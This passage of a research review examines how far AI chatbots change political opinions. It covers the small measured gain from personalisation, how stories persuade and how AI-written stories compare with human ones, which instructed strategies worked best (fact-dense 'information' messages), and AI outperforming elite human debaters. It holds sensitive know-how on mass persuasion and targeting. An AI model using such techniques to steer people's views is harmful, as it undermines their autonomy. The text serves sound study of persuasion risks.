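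Nearly all of the persuasive versions moved opinions, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one on either subject. Only the two single messages isolate the effect of tailoring, because the conversations used personal details as well. The experiments were large enough to detect a gain of about two points but could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

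Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence. The summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. This was reassuring for their purposes, since it meant that neither group had received better arguments than the other. It also means that they tested a fairly narrow kind of tailoring, in which the same argument is worded differently for different people. We can learn less from the results about a chatbot that picks a different argument for each person.

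Experiments without an untailored group have made personalisation look more effective. Lin and colleagues at first found an advantage for personalisation, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added such a group. Analysing only personalised conversations can mislead because they differ in more than their degree of personalisation. For instance, a user who tells the chatbot a lot about herself gives it more information for tailoring its arguments, but she may also be more willing to change her mind. Yazan and colleagues point to the same weakness in an experiment by Costello and colleagues, who identified personalisation as persuasive even though every conversation meant to persuade was personalised.

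### The Levers study

The 2025 *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues included 76,977 British adults across three experiments, enough to detect a gain of half a point. Its 19 models ranged in size from half a billion parameters to the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and were used to argue about 707 political issues.

Each participant rated a position on one issue from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, talked with a chatbot (usually for about nine minutes) and then rated the position again. Independent random draws decided which model she talked to, which of eight strategies it followed (storytelling was one) and whether the system used information about her. This let the researchers compare personalised and unpersonalised conversations across many models and strategies.

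They tried three methods of personalisation:

- **Information in the prompt.** The model received the participant's first rating and her written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Roughly half of the training conversations came with personal information. Besides the rating and the explanation, this covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue was to the participant.
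- **A personalised reward model.** At each turn, a chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would persuade best. In half of the conversations, the reward model also received the participant's personal information.

Across all methods and experiments, personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, but it is small compared with the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading one message from it added 2.94 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.50 points apart in persuasive effect.

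The design probably lowers the figure in two ways. First, the unpersonalised chatbots could still respond to whatever the participant typed, so the 0.43 points measure only what information collected beforehand adds to an ordinary conversation, which is less than the full effect of adapting to a person. Second, the reward model chose only among replies that followed the same strategy. It could pick the best of 12 stories for a participant, for example, but could not switch her to statistics if stories did not persuade her.

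### Tailoring when people have no opinion yet

People often ask chatbots about topics they have no view on. Yazan and colleagues recreated this situation by asking 407 British participants about a flood barrier planned by an invented city, Harborview. Participants read experts' recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. A chatbot running on GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same prepared counterarguments.

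The tailored chatbot introduced its answer as an explanation based on the participant's background, then used analogies from her job, studies or hobbies. The untailored chatbot with a neutral tone was the most persuasive. Tailoring made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive when its tone was neutral, but no less persuasive when its tone was warm.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which they tested. A chatbot that brings up someone's hobby while attacking a flood budget may seem to be trying to win them over. The analogies were also irrelevant to the budget, and irrelevant material tends to weaken the relevant material around it. The extra length cannot fully explain the result, since the warm chatbot's tailored answers were longer by the same amount and were no less persuasive than its untailored ones. Personal references may also have sounded odd from a chatbot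 with an otherwise neutral manner.

This is one experiment, with about 100 people in each group and a P value of 0.03, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The tailoring was also conspicuous because the chatbot mentioned people's personal details, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts, like Argyle and colleagues, told their models to keep such details out of the text. The loss may come from mentioning the details rather than from using them to tailor the argument.

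The participants' decisions showed a different pattern from their ratings. Each of the four versions of the chatbot, including the untailored one, persuaded between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget to reject it, with no detectable difference between versions.

### How much targeting can gain

Tailoring pays only if different people respond best to different messages. Let *e*(*i*, *m*) be the effect of message *m* on person *i*. The value of targeting, *V*, is the average over people of each person's best message effect, minus the effect of the single message that is best on average:

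*V* = average over *i* of [max over *m* of *e*(*i*, *m*)] − max over *m* of [average over *i* of *e*(*i*, *m*)]

Suppose a car-sharing club has two messages, message A about repair bills and message B about scraping ice off the windscreen. Half of car owners worry mainly about money and the other half about inconvenience. The invented figures below show how many points each message moves each group.

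| What the club sends | Owners worried about money | Owners worried about inconvenience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B to everyone | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| The better message, with perfect profiles | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The message the profile suggests, with 80% accuracy | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

If the club can send only one message, it should send A, which moves people by 5 points on average. With perfect profiles, it could send A to the first group and B to the second, for an average of 5.5. Targeting therefore adds 0.5 points, even though the better message for each group outperforms the other by 2 points in the first group and 1 point in the second.

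If the profiles are right only 80% of the time, more than half of this gain is lost. In the first group, 80% of owners get A and move 6 points, while 20% get B and move 4, for an average of 5.6. The second group likewise averages 4.8. The overall average is 5.2, only 0.2 points more than if everyone got A. The gain disappears when accuracy falls to two-thirds, and below that a club that used its profiles would do worse than one that sent A to everyone.

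Targeting is worthwhile only if different people respond best to different messages. If message A moved two groups by 12 and 4 points and message B moved them by 6 and 3, the first group would be much easier to persuade, but A would be the better choice for both, so targeting would add nothing. Political messages often seem to work like this. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which persuasive messages moved different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. When Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial opinions, some groups moved further than others, but within each group the different kinds of message worked about equally well.

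The formula assumes that the sender knows each message's effect on each person. A language model given a list of facts about a reader has to guess these effects, so its real gain can be negative. Tappin and colleagues instead learned the effects from data, by testing messages on a sample of people in advance and using machine learning to work out which messages suited which groups. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, this approach had a significant advantage over untargeted messages, but only on some issues. A model that writes new messages for each reader has more options to choose from, so its maximum possible gain is higher. But it has no such test results to guide the choice unless its developer collects them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their reward model.

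### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compared different things. The personality experiments mostly compared messages that matched the recipient's personality well with messages that matched it poorly, and the main result of the debate experiment compares GPT-4 with people. The formula instead compares the tailored message with the best untailored one. Experiments that made this comparison, using the same model for both messages and measuring opinion, found that tailoring produced a small gain, a loss or no clear difference.

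The strength of the untailored message matters for the same reason. A model told to write the most persuasive message it can will probably choose an argument with broad appeal, and a tailored message has to be more persuasive than that. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring did worst on sanctions against China, where the untailored message was strongest, and best on digital privacy, where it was weaker. But on privacy, messages tailored to the wrong facts about the reader did just as well, so accurate knowledge of the reader cannot have been the reason. The experiment also covered only four issues, which is too few to establish a pattern.

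#### Which traits matter

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study how to match messages to people's psychology, replied to Hackenburg and Margetts in a published letter. They objected that GPT-4 had barely personalised its messages. They also argued that tailoring to "simple sociodemographics" could be expected to fail, and that researchers should use richer psychological characteristics such as personality and moral values.

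The reasoning is that tailoring a message to a trait can help only if the trait affects how the person sees the issue. A 50-year-old woman may not consider sanctions on China with her age or sex in mind, and if she doesn't, a message aimed at women of 50 will be no more persuasive to her than an untailored one. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article from the business school where Teeny works, gives an example from marketing. An advertiser might show a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan because the genres seem close, without knowing that this fan dislikes dragons and elves.

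In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the personalisation had been slight. In their own data, readers of tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say that the message would best persuade someone somewhat like themselves. But they called the argument about traits puzzling. Decades of political research have linked party, race, age and gender to people's political attitudes and to how they receive messages. Campaigns also have this information about voters but seldom have personality scores.

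In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues went beyond demographics and let their systems use the participant's own explanation of her opinion, her confidence in it and how much she cared about the issue. It is hard to think of information more relevant to changing someone's mind on an issue, yet the gain from tailoring stayed below one point. This counts against the idea that better data would make tailoring powerful, although it leaves tailoring to personality and moral values untested.

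The practical objection has weakened since 2024. Kellogg Insight reports Teeny's view that chat histories give companies insight into people's private thoughts, so companies may now be able to infer psychological traits. But profiles made from chat histories contain many errors, and the car-club example shows how quickly errors cancel out a small gain.

According to Kellogg Insight, existing research commonly finds that individualised messages outperform generic ones. That describes the studies of ratings and purchase intentions better than the political experiments. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to randomly assign each person to a message matched to their personality, a message matched to their demographics or an untailored message, and then measure their opinions or behaviour. None of the experiments described here did this.

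#### Whether the user already has an opinion

People's prior opinions limit how much any message can persuade them. Support for renewable energy was already so high that none of the messages by Hackenburg and Margetts had a detectable effect, tailored or not. In the Levers study, by contrast, conversations moved participants by an average of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed.

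Strongly held opinions might be harder to shift with personal data. Salvi and colleagues sorted their debate topics by how strongly people tend to feel about them. GPT-4 with personal data clearly outperformed human debaters on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strong. This is limited evidence of a difference. On the strong-opinion topics, GPT-4's odds of persuading people were still 64% higher than the human debaters', and that estimate was very imprecise because it came from only a third of the debates.

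Tailoring may also work better when people already have an opinion, because the chatbot can respond to their reasons. If a car owner has explained that she needs her car for night shifts, a chatbot can answer that objection. The participants in the Harborview experiment had no objections yet, so the chatbot could refer only to their jobs and hobbies, which had nothing to do with flooding. This could help explain why tailoring did so badly there. But unlike in the other experiments, the chatbot also referred openly to personal details, and nobody has yet tested the effects of prior opinions and open references separately.

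### What a small gain means at scale

No individual would notice a shift of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, but it might matter to a campaign or a company because it adds up over many conversations. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to a million people and moves them by an average of 9.4 points without personalisation. If personalisation adds 0.43 points, the total shift increases by as much as it would if the chatbot talked to about 46,000 more people, or about 5% more, without personalisation (0.43 × 1,000,000 / 9.4).

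A campaign that can easily find more people to talk to can ignore personal data and lose little. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will readily have long political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid survey. If they are right, 5% more influence over those who do would be valuable. A company that already holds the data could also add a profile to a prompt at almost no cost.

The 0.43-point gain from personalisation cannot be converted into a number of votes, because the experiments did not measure whether anybody voted differently. The gain would probably also fade. If it shrank at the same rate as the overall effect of talking to GPT-4o, less than 0.2 points would remain after a month.

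A small average gain can also come from a larger effect on a few people. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in ten moved by 4.3 points and the rest did not move. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people. This could be a chance finding, because age was one of several characteristics they checked, and older people may be easier to persuade with any message. If older people do respond more to tailoring itself, a sender could use personal data only where it helps and send everyone else the untailored message.

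## How stories change beliefs

A story can change what people believe about the real world, even when they know it is fiction. On average, it persuades at most slightly better than a plain message on the same subject. Most of the evidence comes from printed tales, films and radio dramas rather than AI-written stories. The leading explanation is that people absorbed in a story raise fewer objections to it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that stories persuade.

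### Measuring absorption

The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared reading to a journey from which the traveller returns somewhat changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) turned this idea into a scale and tested it on students at Ohio State University. The students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death while she is out with her older sister. Readers could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, though the text contains no argument for either.

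The researchers measured transportation by having the students rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, for a total score between 15 and 105. Eleven statements could apply to any story, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". The other four were about how vividly the students had pictured particular characters. As a check on the scale, Green and Brock wrote a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes the girl giggle and nobody dies. Scores averaged 62 for this version and 74 for the murder story.

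In the first three experiments, the researchers divided readers into a more absorbed and a less absorbed half. With the results combined, the more absorbed readers thought violence more likely, wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients and liked the two sisters more. In the largest experiment, the two halves' beliefs about violence differed by about 0.3 standard deviations. Presenting the story as fiction rather than as a newspaper report made little difference, although many readers could not remember which it was.

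Nobody had controlled how absorbed these readers became, so people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading. The students' earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became, but absorption predicted some of the changes in belief. A third factor, such as being easily moved, could still have caused both the absorption and the changes in belief.

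The fourth experiment directly varied how absorbed readers were in a story. About 165 students read a short story about a boy and his dog, starving on an ice floe, who each resist the urge to kill the other until a pilot rescues them. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). All the students then rated statements about loyalty and friendship.

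| Group | Absorption (15 to 105) | Agreement with the story's values (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No story, or an unrelated one | – | 4.50 |
| Read while looking for difficult words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Read normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |

The distracting task removed more than half of the story's effect on beliefs. This is better evidence that absorption matters, but the task may also have made people take in less of the plot, since students who looked for difficult words mentioned fewer story elements afterwards. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for a short test of recall (P = 0.10), but it remained significant when they adjusted for the number of elements mentioned (P = 0.04). The comparison with the control group is also less reliable, because most of that group answered the questions at the end of an unrelated study.

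Lowering readers' absorption in a story has proved easier than raising it. *Narrative Transportation*, a review by Green and Appel (2024), reports that people told to immerse themselves have not become more absorbed than people reading normally. Showing people favourable reviews beforehand has increased absorption, as has having them practise forming vivid mental images. Those who had practised were also more helpful to others after reading.

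### Identification, counterarguing and imagery

Identification means temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals and becoming less aware of oneself. It often accompanies absorption, but a reader can be absorbed in an account of a murder without taking on anyone's perspective. In an experiment by Sestir and Green, viewers who had to concentrate on a film's colours felt less absorbed but identified with the main character as much as other viewers did.

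Characters who change their minds can be especially persuasive. Green and Appel describe an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination among African Americans in which a narrator who was sceptical at first but came to support the vaccine was more effective than one who had favoured it from the start. A doubtful reader can identify with the sceptic and then follow her to a different conclusion. Trust in the character also matters. A story about fuel-efficient driving produced stronger intentions to drive that way when the character who recommended it seemed trustworthy.

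Counterarguing means silently objecting to a message while taking it in. Absorbed readers may do less of it because the plot occupies their attention and because stopping to object would spoil their enjoyment. *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) recounts a stronger claim by the communication researchers Slater and Rouner, who argued that readers cannot be fully absorbed in a story while counterarguing.

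Green and Brock tested the idea by asking 69 students to go back over "Murder at the Mall" and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled between ten and eleven. This fits the theory, but noticing implausible details could also have made students less absorbed. The same problem affects Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), in which 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion. The more absorbed students found the story more realistic, but perhaps they were more absorbed because it seemed realistic to them.

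Comparisons between types of message avoid this problem, because researchers can assign the messages at random. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, Ratcliff and Sun found that stories provoked less resistance than non-narrative messages, even when the intention to persuade was obvious. They counted counterarguing, anger and a feeling of being pressured as resistance. But stories can also provoke their own kind of resistance. Green and Appel report that people who find a narrative advertisement corny or oversentimental are less absorbed in it.

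Mental imagery may persuade by making a distant event feel close. People form strong attitudes from direct experience, and Green and Brock suggest that a vivid story can partly imitate it. A reader's real experience can strengthen or destroy this effect. A story about the convenience of a car-sharing club may work well on someone who has enjoyed using one, but someone who once waited for a club car that never came will probably start to read critically. Few experiments have tested imagery directly, so its role is less certain than its place in the theory suggests.

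### How large the effects are

The size of a story's effect depends heavily on what the story is compared with. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled experiments that compared a story with a control condition. The correlation between receiving a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs and intentions, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour.

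*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 newer experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. In most of them, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) and *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) compare stories with non-narrative messages such as brochures. The table converts all the results to standard deviations.

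| Meta-analysis | Story compared with | Average advantage of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | A control condition | 0.35 to 0.47, depending on the outcome |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.24 |
| Shen and colleagues | A non-narrative health message | 0.13 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A non-narrative message, mostly on health | 0.14 |

The last two figures are the relevant ones for choosing between a story and an argument. Both are slightly below a fifth of a standard deviation, which O'Keefe and Hoeken found to be the typical difference in persuasiveness between two forms of message.

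Even this small advantage may not come from the storytelling. Oschatz and Marker required a non-narrative comparison message, but it did not have to contain the same information as the story. If a film about cancer screening mentions that the test is painless and the leaflet does not, the film may be more persuasive because of that extra argument rather than its plot. Rahmani and colleagues separately analysed 14 comparisons in which the two messages carried equivalent information, and found no statistically significant difference. Their estimate for attitudes favoured stories by 0.44 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 1.43, so these comparisons provide very little evidence either way.

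The evidence on written stories, the kind a text chatbot would produce, is contradictory. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for audio and video but not for print. In the studies that Oschatz and Marker collected, print had the larger effect (0.23 against 0.08 immediately afterwards), though that difference could be due to chance.

Published estimates may also be too high. If journals prefer striking results, small studies will tend to be published only when they happen to find a big effect. Rahmani and colleagues checked 377 findings for this pattern and saw no sign of it. However, their check would miss researchers reporting only the most favourable of several outcomes, which can happen in a study of any size. Another reason for caution is that stories had an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories, where participants had little choice but to watch, but 0.11 in field experiments,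 with an interval that included zero.

Absorption explains little of the advantage that stories have over other messages. Using the few studies that had measured it, Oschatz and Marker estimated that absorption accounted for about 0.01 standard deviations of the immediate advantage, leaving 0.13 unexplained. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few studies, but it does not support the idea that stories outperform other messages mainly because they are absorbing.

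### How long the effects last

A story's advantage might shrink over time, because people tend to hold on to conclusions they reached by weighing arguments carefully, and an absorbed reader may not have weighed any. It might also grow, because people keep thinking about a good story after it ends.

Oschatz and Marker found 14 experiments that measured opinions or behaviour both immediately and again between a day and six months later. The average advantage of stories was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later. These figures are the gap between two messages, so both messages may have lost some of their effect. The later estimate is also imprecise enough that the gap could have halved.

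The advantage was smaller in studies with longer delays, by about 0.002 standard deviations per day of delay. Oschatz and Marker describe this slope as close to zero, but over 60 days, roughly the average delay, it would add up to 0.12 standard deviations, which is most of the advantage.

Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when it was measured immediately and 0.20 when it was measured later, again compared with no message or an unrelated one. The two figures come largely from different studies, but in almost all the studies that measured the same people both soon after a story and much later, the effect declined. A story's effect can therefore last for months, but it usually fades, as the effects of other messages do.

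Any lasting effect may depend more on a story's structure than on how absorbing it is. In the analysis by Oschatz and Marker, absorption did not explain any of the delayed advantage of stories. Green and Appel suggest that stories affect memory mainly through their narrative structure, and that absorption may add to the effect. A plot has more links of cause and effect than a list of reasons does, so remembering one event can help a person recall the next.

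### Anecdotes and statistics

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Its explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. If so, statistics would be better for convincing people that a disease is common, and a patient's story would be better for getting them to book a test.

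Oschatz and Marker's results agree with this only on intentions. They found that stories had an advantage over other messages for attitudes, but found no clear difference for beliefs. The conflict may be due to the comparison messages, such as brochures, which need not contain any statistics.

Stories also tend to persuade less than plain facts when the case for something is strong. Green and Appel cite experiments by Krause and Rucker in which people thought less about arguments presented in a story. This helps weak arguments by protecting them from scrutiny, but strong arguments benefit from being examined. An honest adviser with good evidence could therefore be less persuasive when telling a story.

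A single case can mislead people even when they know it is unusual. Strange and Leung had participants read a story about a student who drops out of high school, and told some of them that the case was not typical. The story still influenced those readers' beliefs about why students drop out. Such a warning does not include figures on typical cases, so the vivid case may still be the only evidence a reader has.

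Stories also have the advantage that people choose to read them, which laboratory experiments usually hide. Knobloch-Westerwick and Sarge found that readers spent longer on weight-loss messages about individual people than on messages with general figures, and that the individual cases changed behaviour more. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that attracting an audience may be the main strength of narrative entertainment.

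### Stories in real arguments

Most of these experiments used complete stories, but in an argument people often tell only a fragment of one. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) studied such fragments in 963,253 comments posted from 2013 to 2015 on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a delta to comments that change their minds. Seven students rated 620 posts and comments on how much they told a story and on particular narrative features. The researchers then trained language models on these ratings and used the models to score the rest.

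Comments that were more like stories earned more deltas. A story score one standard deviation higher went with 57% higher odds of a delta, after adjusting for length and for repeated comments by the same people. This would raise an average comment's chance of earning a delta from about 1.1% to about 1.8%. The next table shows the result for each feature with the others held constant.

| Feature | What it means | Odds of a delta, per standard deviation | Odds of a delta, present against absent |
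|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Missing details about past events | +82% | +105% |
| Suspense | Hints of events still to come | +16% | +35% |
| Event sequencing | Events in a clear order in time | +6% | +19% |
| Agency | Consistent characters who drive the action | +3% | +17% |
| Surprise | Information that overturns what the reader assumed | −11% | +51% |

Curiosity had the strongest link with success. The result for suspense fits an earlier finding that film viewers concentrate most at suspenseful moments. Surprise was linked with failure when the researchers used its full range of scores, but with success when they recorded only whether it was present. They suggest that a little surprise helps but too much breaks the reader's engagement. The reversal could also arise because surprise often accompanies curiosity, which makes the two hard to separate.

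The overall link depends on how researchers identify stories. Two earlier studies of the same forum, one also by Nabhani and colleagues, used a different classifier and found a weaker link or none. The seven students also often disagreed about what counted as a story.

These are correlations, because commenters chose whether to tell a story. The analysis also included nearly every comment on the forum, so a short joke or a reply to another commenter would count as a failed argument. Such comments rarely contain stories, which could make storytelling look more effective than it is. People might also be more willing to change their minds about dating advice than about abortion, and dating may invite more stories. Commenters who have lived through the thing under discussion have a story to tell and probably know more about it, and that knowledge may be why they received the delta.

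## AI-written stories compared with human stories and with facts

Language models can write stories that persuade about as well as the human-written ones used in research, though readers sometimes find the AI-written stories less absorbing. But when researchers told chatbots which method to use to change people's minds about policy, storytelling worked less well than giving facts. That result comes from short political conversations, and it has not held for every newer model.

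### ChatGPT's versions of published stories

*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments comparing human stories from earlier persuasion research with versions by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. ChatGPT wrote three stories from descriptions and materials in the original studies. More than 2,000 people took part, according to the researchers' article in Down To Earth, and half of the stories were labelled as AI-written.

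The ChatGPT versions were about as persuasive as the originals and often as absorbing. Readers counterargued less against them in two of the experiments and about as much in the other. These results fit poorly with the theory that stories persuade by absorbing people so deeply that they stop objecting, because the ChatGPT versions drew fewer objections without being more absorbing or more persuasive. Perhaps the text gave readers less to object to. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu describes AI writing as consistent and logical, but adds that "it is still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are".

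Three stories are too few to represent fiction in general. ChatGPT also had human material to work from, so the experiments did not test whether it could invent a persuasive plot by itself.

### The effect of an "AI-written" label

Chu and Liu put the AI label on some human stories and withheld it from some ChatGPT stories, so they could separate the effect of the text from the effect of who readers believed wrote it. The label made stories less absorbing and less persuasive and led readers to counterargue more, whether a human or ChatGPT had written the story.

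Messingschlager and Appel (2022) also studied this effect by giving people identical stories with different labels. Appel, Malecki and colleagues report in *I, ChatGPT* that the AI label reduced absorption by about 0.45 standard deviations in two comparisons. The reduction was smaller for science fiction than for stories set in the present.

A label seems to matter less for arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This may be because a reader can judge an argument about car insurance without caring who wrote it, whereas a story about grief may lose its force if nobody felt the grief. Chatbots would then be at a disadvantage when telling stories, since their users know they are talking to an AI. A company that publishes AI-written stories without a label would avoid this disadvantage. It may also have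 shrunk since these experiments, as people have become used to AI writing.

### Absorption and pacing

An AI-written story can be less absorbing than a human one even when it isn't labelled as AI-written. Appel and colleagues gave 100 German students 50 minutes, without internet access, to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on an assigned topic, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote stories on the same 100 topics. Each of 380 other people read one of the 200 stories. Those who read AI stories were less absorbed than those who read human stories, but found them just as novel and entertaining.

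ChatGPT used fewer personal pronouns, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for the difference in absorption. "The plan succeeded and the shop filled up" reports an event from outside, while "She had told nobody her plan, and now they were all coming in" tells it from the saleswoman's point of view. But the researchers did not vary the pronouns experimentally, so stories with more pronouns may have been more absorbing for another reason, such as having more scenes between people. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

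Newer models still have trouble with pacing. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, had models continue human-written stand-up routines and suspense stories. Without special guidance, a model tended to put a punchline in nearly every passage, whereas comedians alternate between setups and punchlines. Li and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the usual training rewards coherent, conventional text and so makes the writing less dramatic.

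To fix this, they trained a small model on human stories to predict how funny or suspenseful the next passage should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger model, such as GPT-5.5, then wrote six versions of the passage, and the system kept the one closest to the predicted score. This brought the pattern of humour or suspense 12% to 35% closer to that of the human stories. Showing the model a similar human story as an example improved the match by less than 5%, and sometimes did not help.

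Another AI model did the scoring. Its ratings broadly agreed with those of ten human readers, but differences of less than 10 points meant little. Li and colleagues did not measure absorption or persuasion, so their results do not show whether better pacing changes minds. It might, since comments on ChangeMyView that hinted at events still to come were more likely to earn a delta.

### Persuasive explanations in human decisions

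Some researchers call any explanation in flowing prose a "narrative". *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* uses the word this way, so its results concern fluent explanations rather than stories with characters. The 320 participants each made 20 judgements about either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time, and some also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of each prediction.

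People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, while the extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect and also slowed people down. None of the explanations made people's judgements more accurate, because they also led people to follow the AI more often when it was wrong.

Explanations would therefore make users more likely to follow an AI's advice, but would not make their answers more accurate. The explanations always supported the model's actual prediction, so the experiment did not test what happens when an AI argues for an answer despite having evidence that the answer is wrong.

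### Eight instructions for a persuasive chatbot

The table compares the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots in the Levers study, showing how many percentage points more or less persuasive each one was than the basic instruction. The second-best instruction scored 1.37, which is therefore the upper limit for the rest.

| Instruction | What the chatbot should do | Difference from basic |
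|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build compelling narratives | At most +1.37 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | At most +1.37 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | At most +1.37 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the strategies | At most +1.37 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
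| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the user's moral values | Below 0 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | Below 0 |

Storytelling did at least 0.92 points worse than information. The poor results for moral reframing and deep canvassing are more surprising, because both had worked for human campaigners. They may be partly because a chatbot that spends several turns listening has fewer left to make its case.

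Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of information to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. This measure includes statements such as "Most cars stand parked for over 20 hours a day" and excludes ones such as "Tomas dreaded the winter". Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Across all the versions of the chatbot, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The strength of the link is uncertain, however, because the correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

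#### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gave newer models the same information instruction and found no overall advantage. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants and a higher minimum wage. The next table shows the second experiment's results as the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

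| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. The loss for GPT is more convincing because an older version, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment (12.7 points against 17.1).

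Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers was almost uncorrelated with how far opinions moved. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest correlation, and rebutting the user had a negative one. These correlations don't show that the strategies caused the differences, because a chatbot may suggest an action when the user is already starting to agree, or rebut her when she still disagrees.

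These experiments covered only two policies, so they cannot overturn a result that covered 707 issues. They do show that "use facts" is not the best instruction for every model. A newer model told only to persuade may already offer enough evidence, and asking for more may leave less room for something else that works.

### AI against elite debaters

Debaters train to assemble facts quickly, so they are a hard test for the claim-density explanation. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people whose opinions or donations persuaders tried to change. The AI moved opinions further than the 56 debaters did, although all of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had also chosen the policy positions by vote, received about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of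 £1,000.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 returning debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They also slowed another version of the AI and shortened its replies to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
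|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The gap for uncoached debaters is wider here than the 4.6 points given earlier, because this analysis compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. Coaching improved the debaters by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

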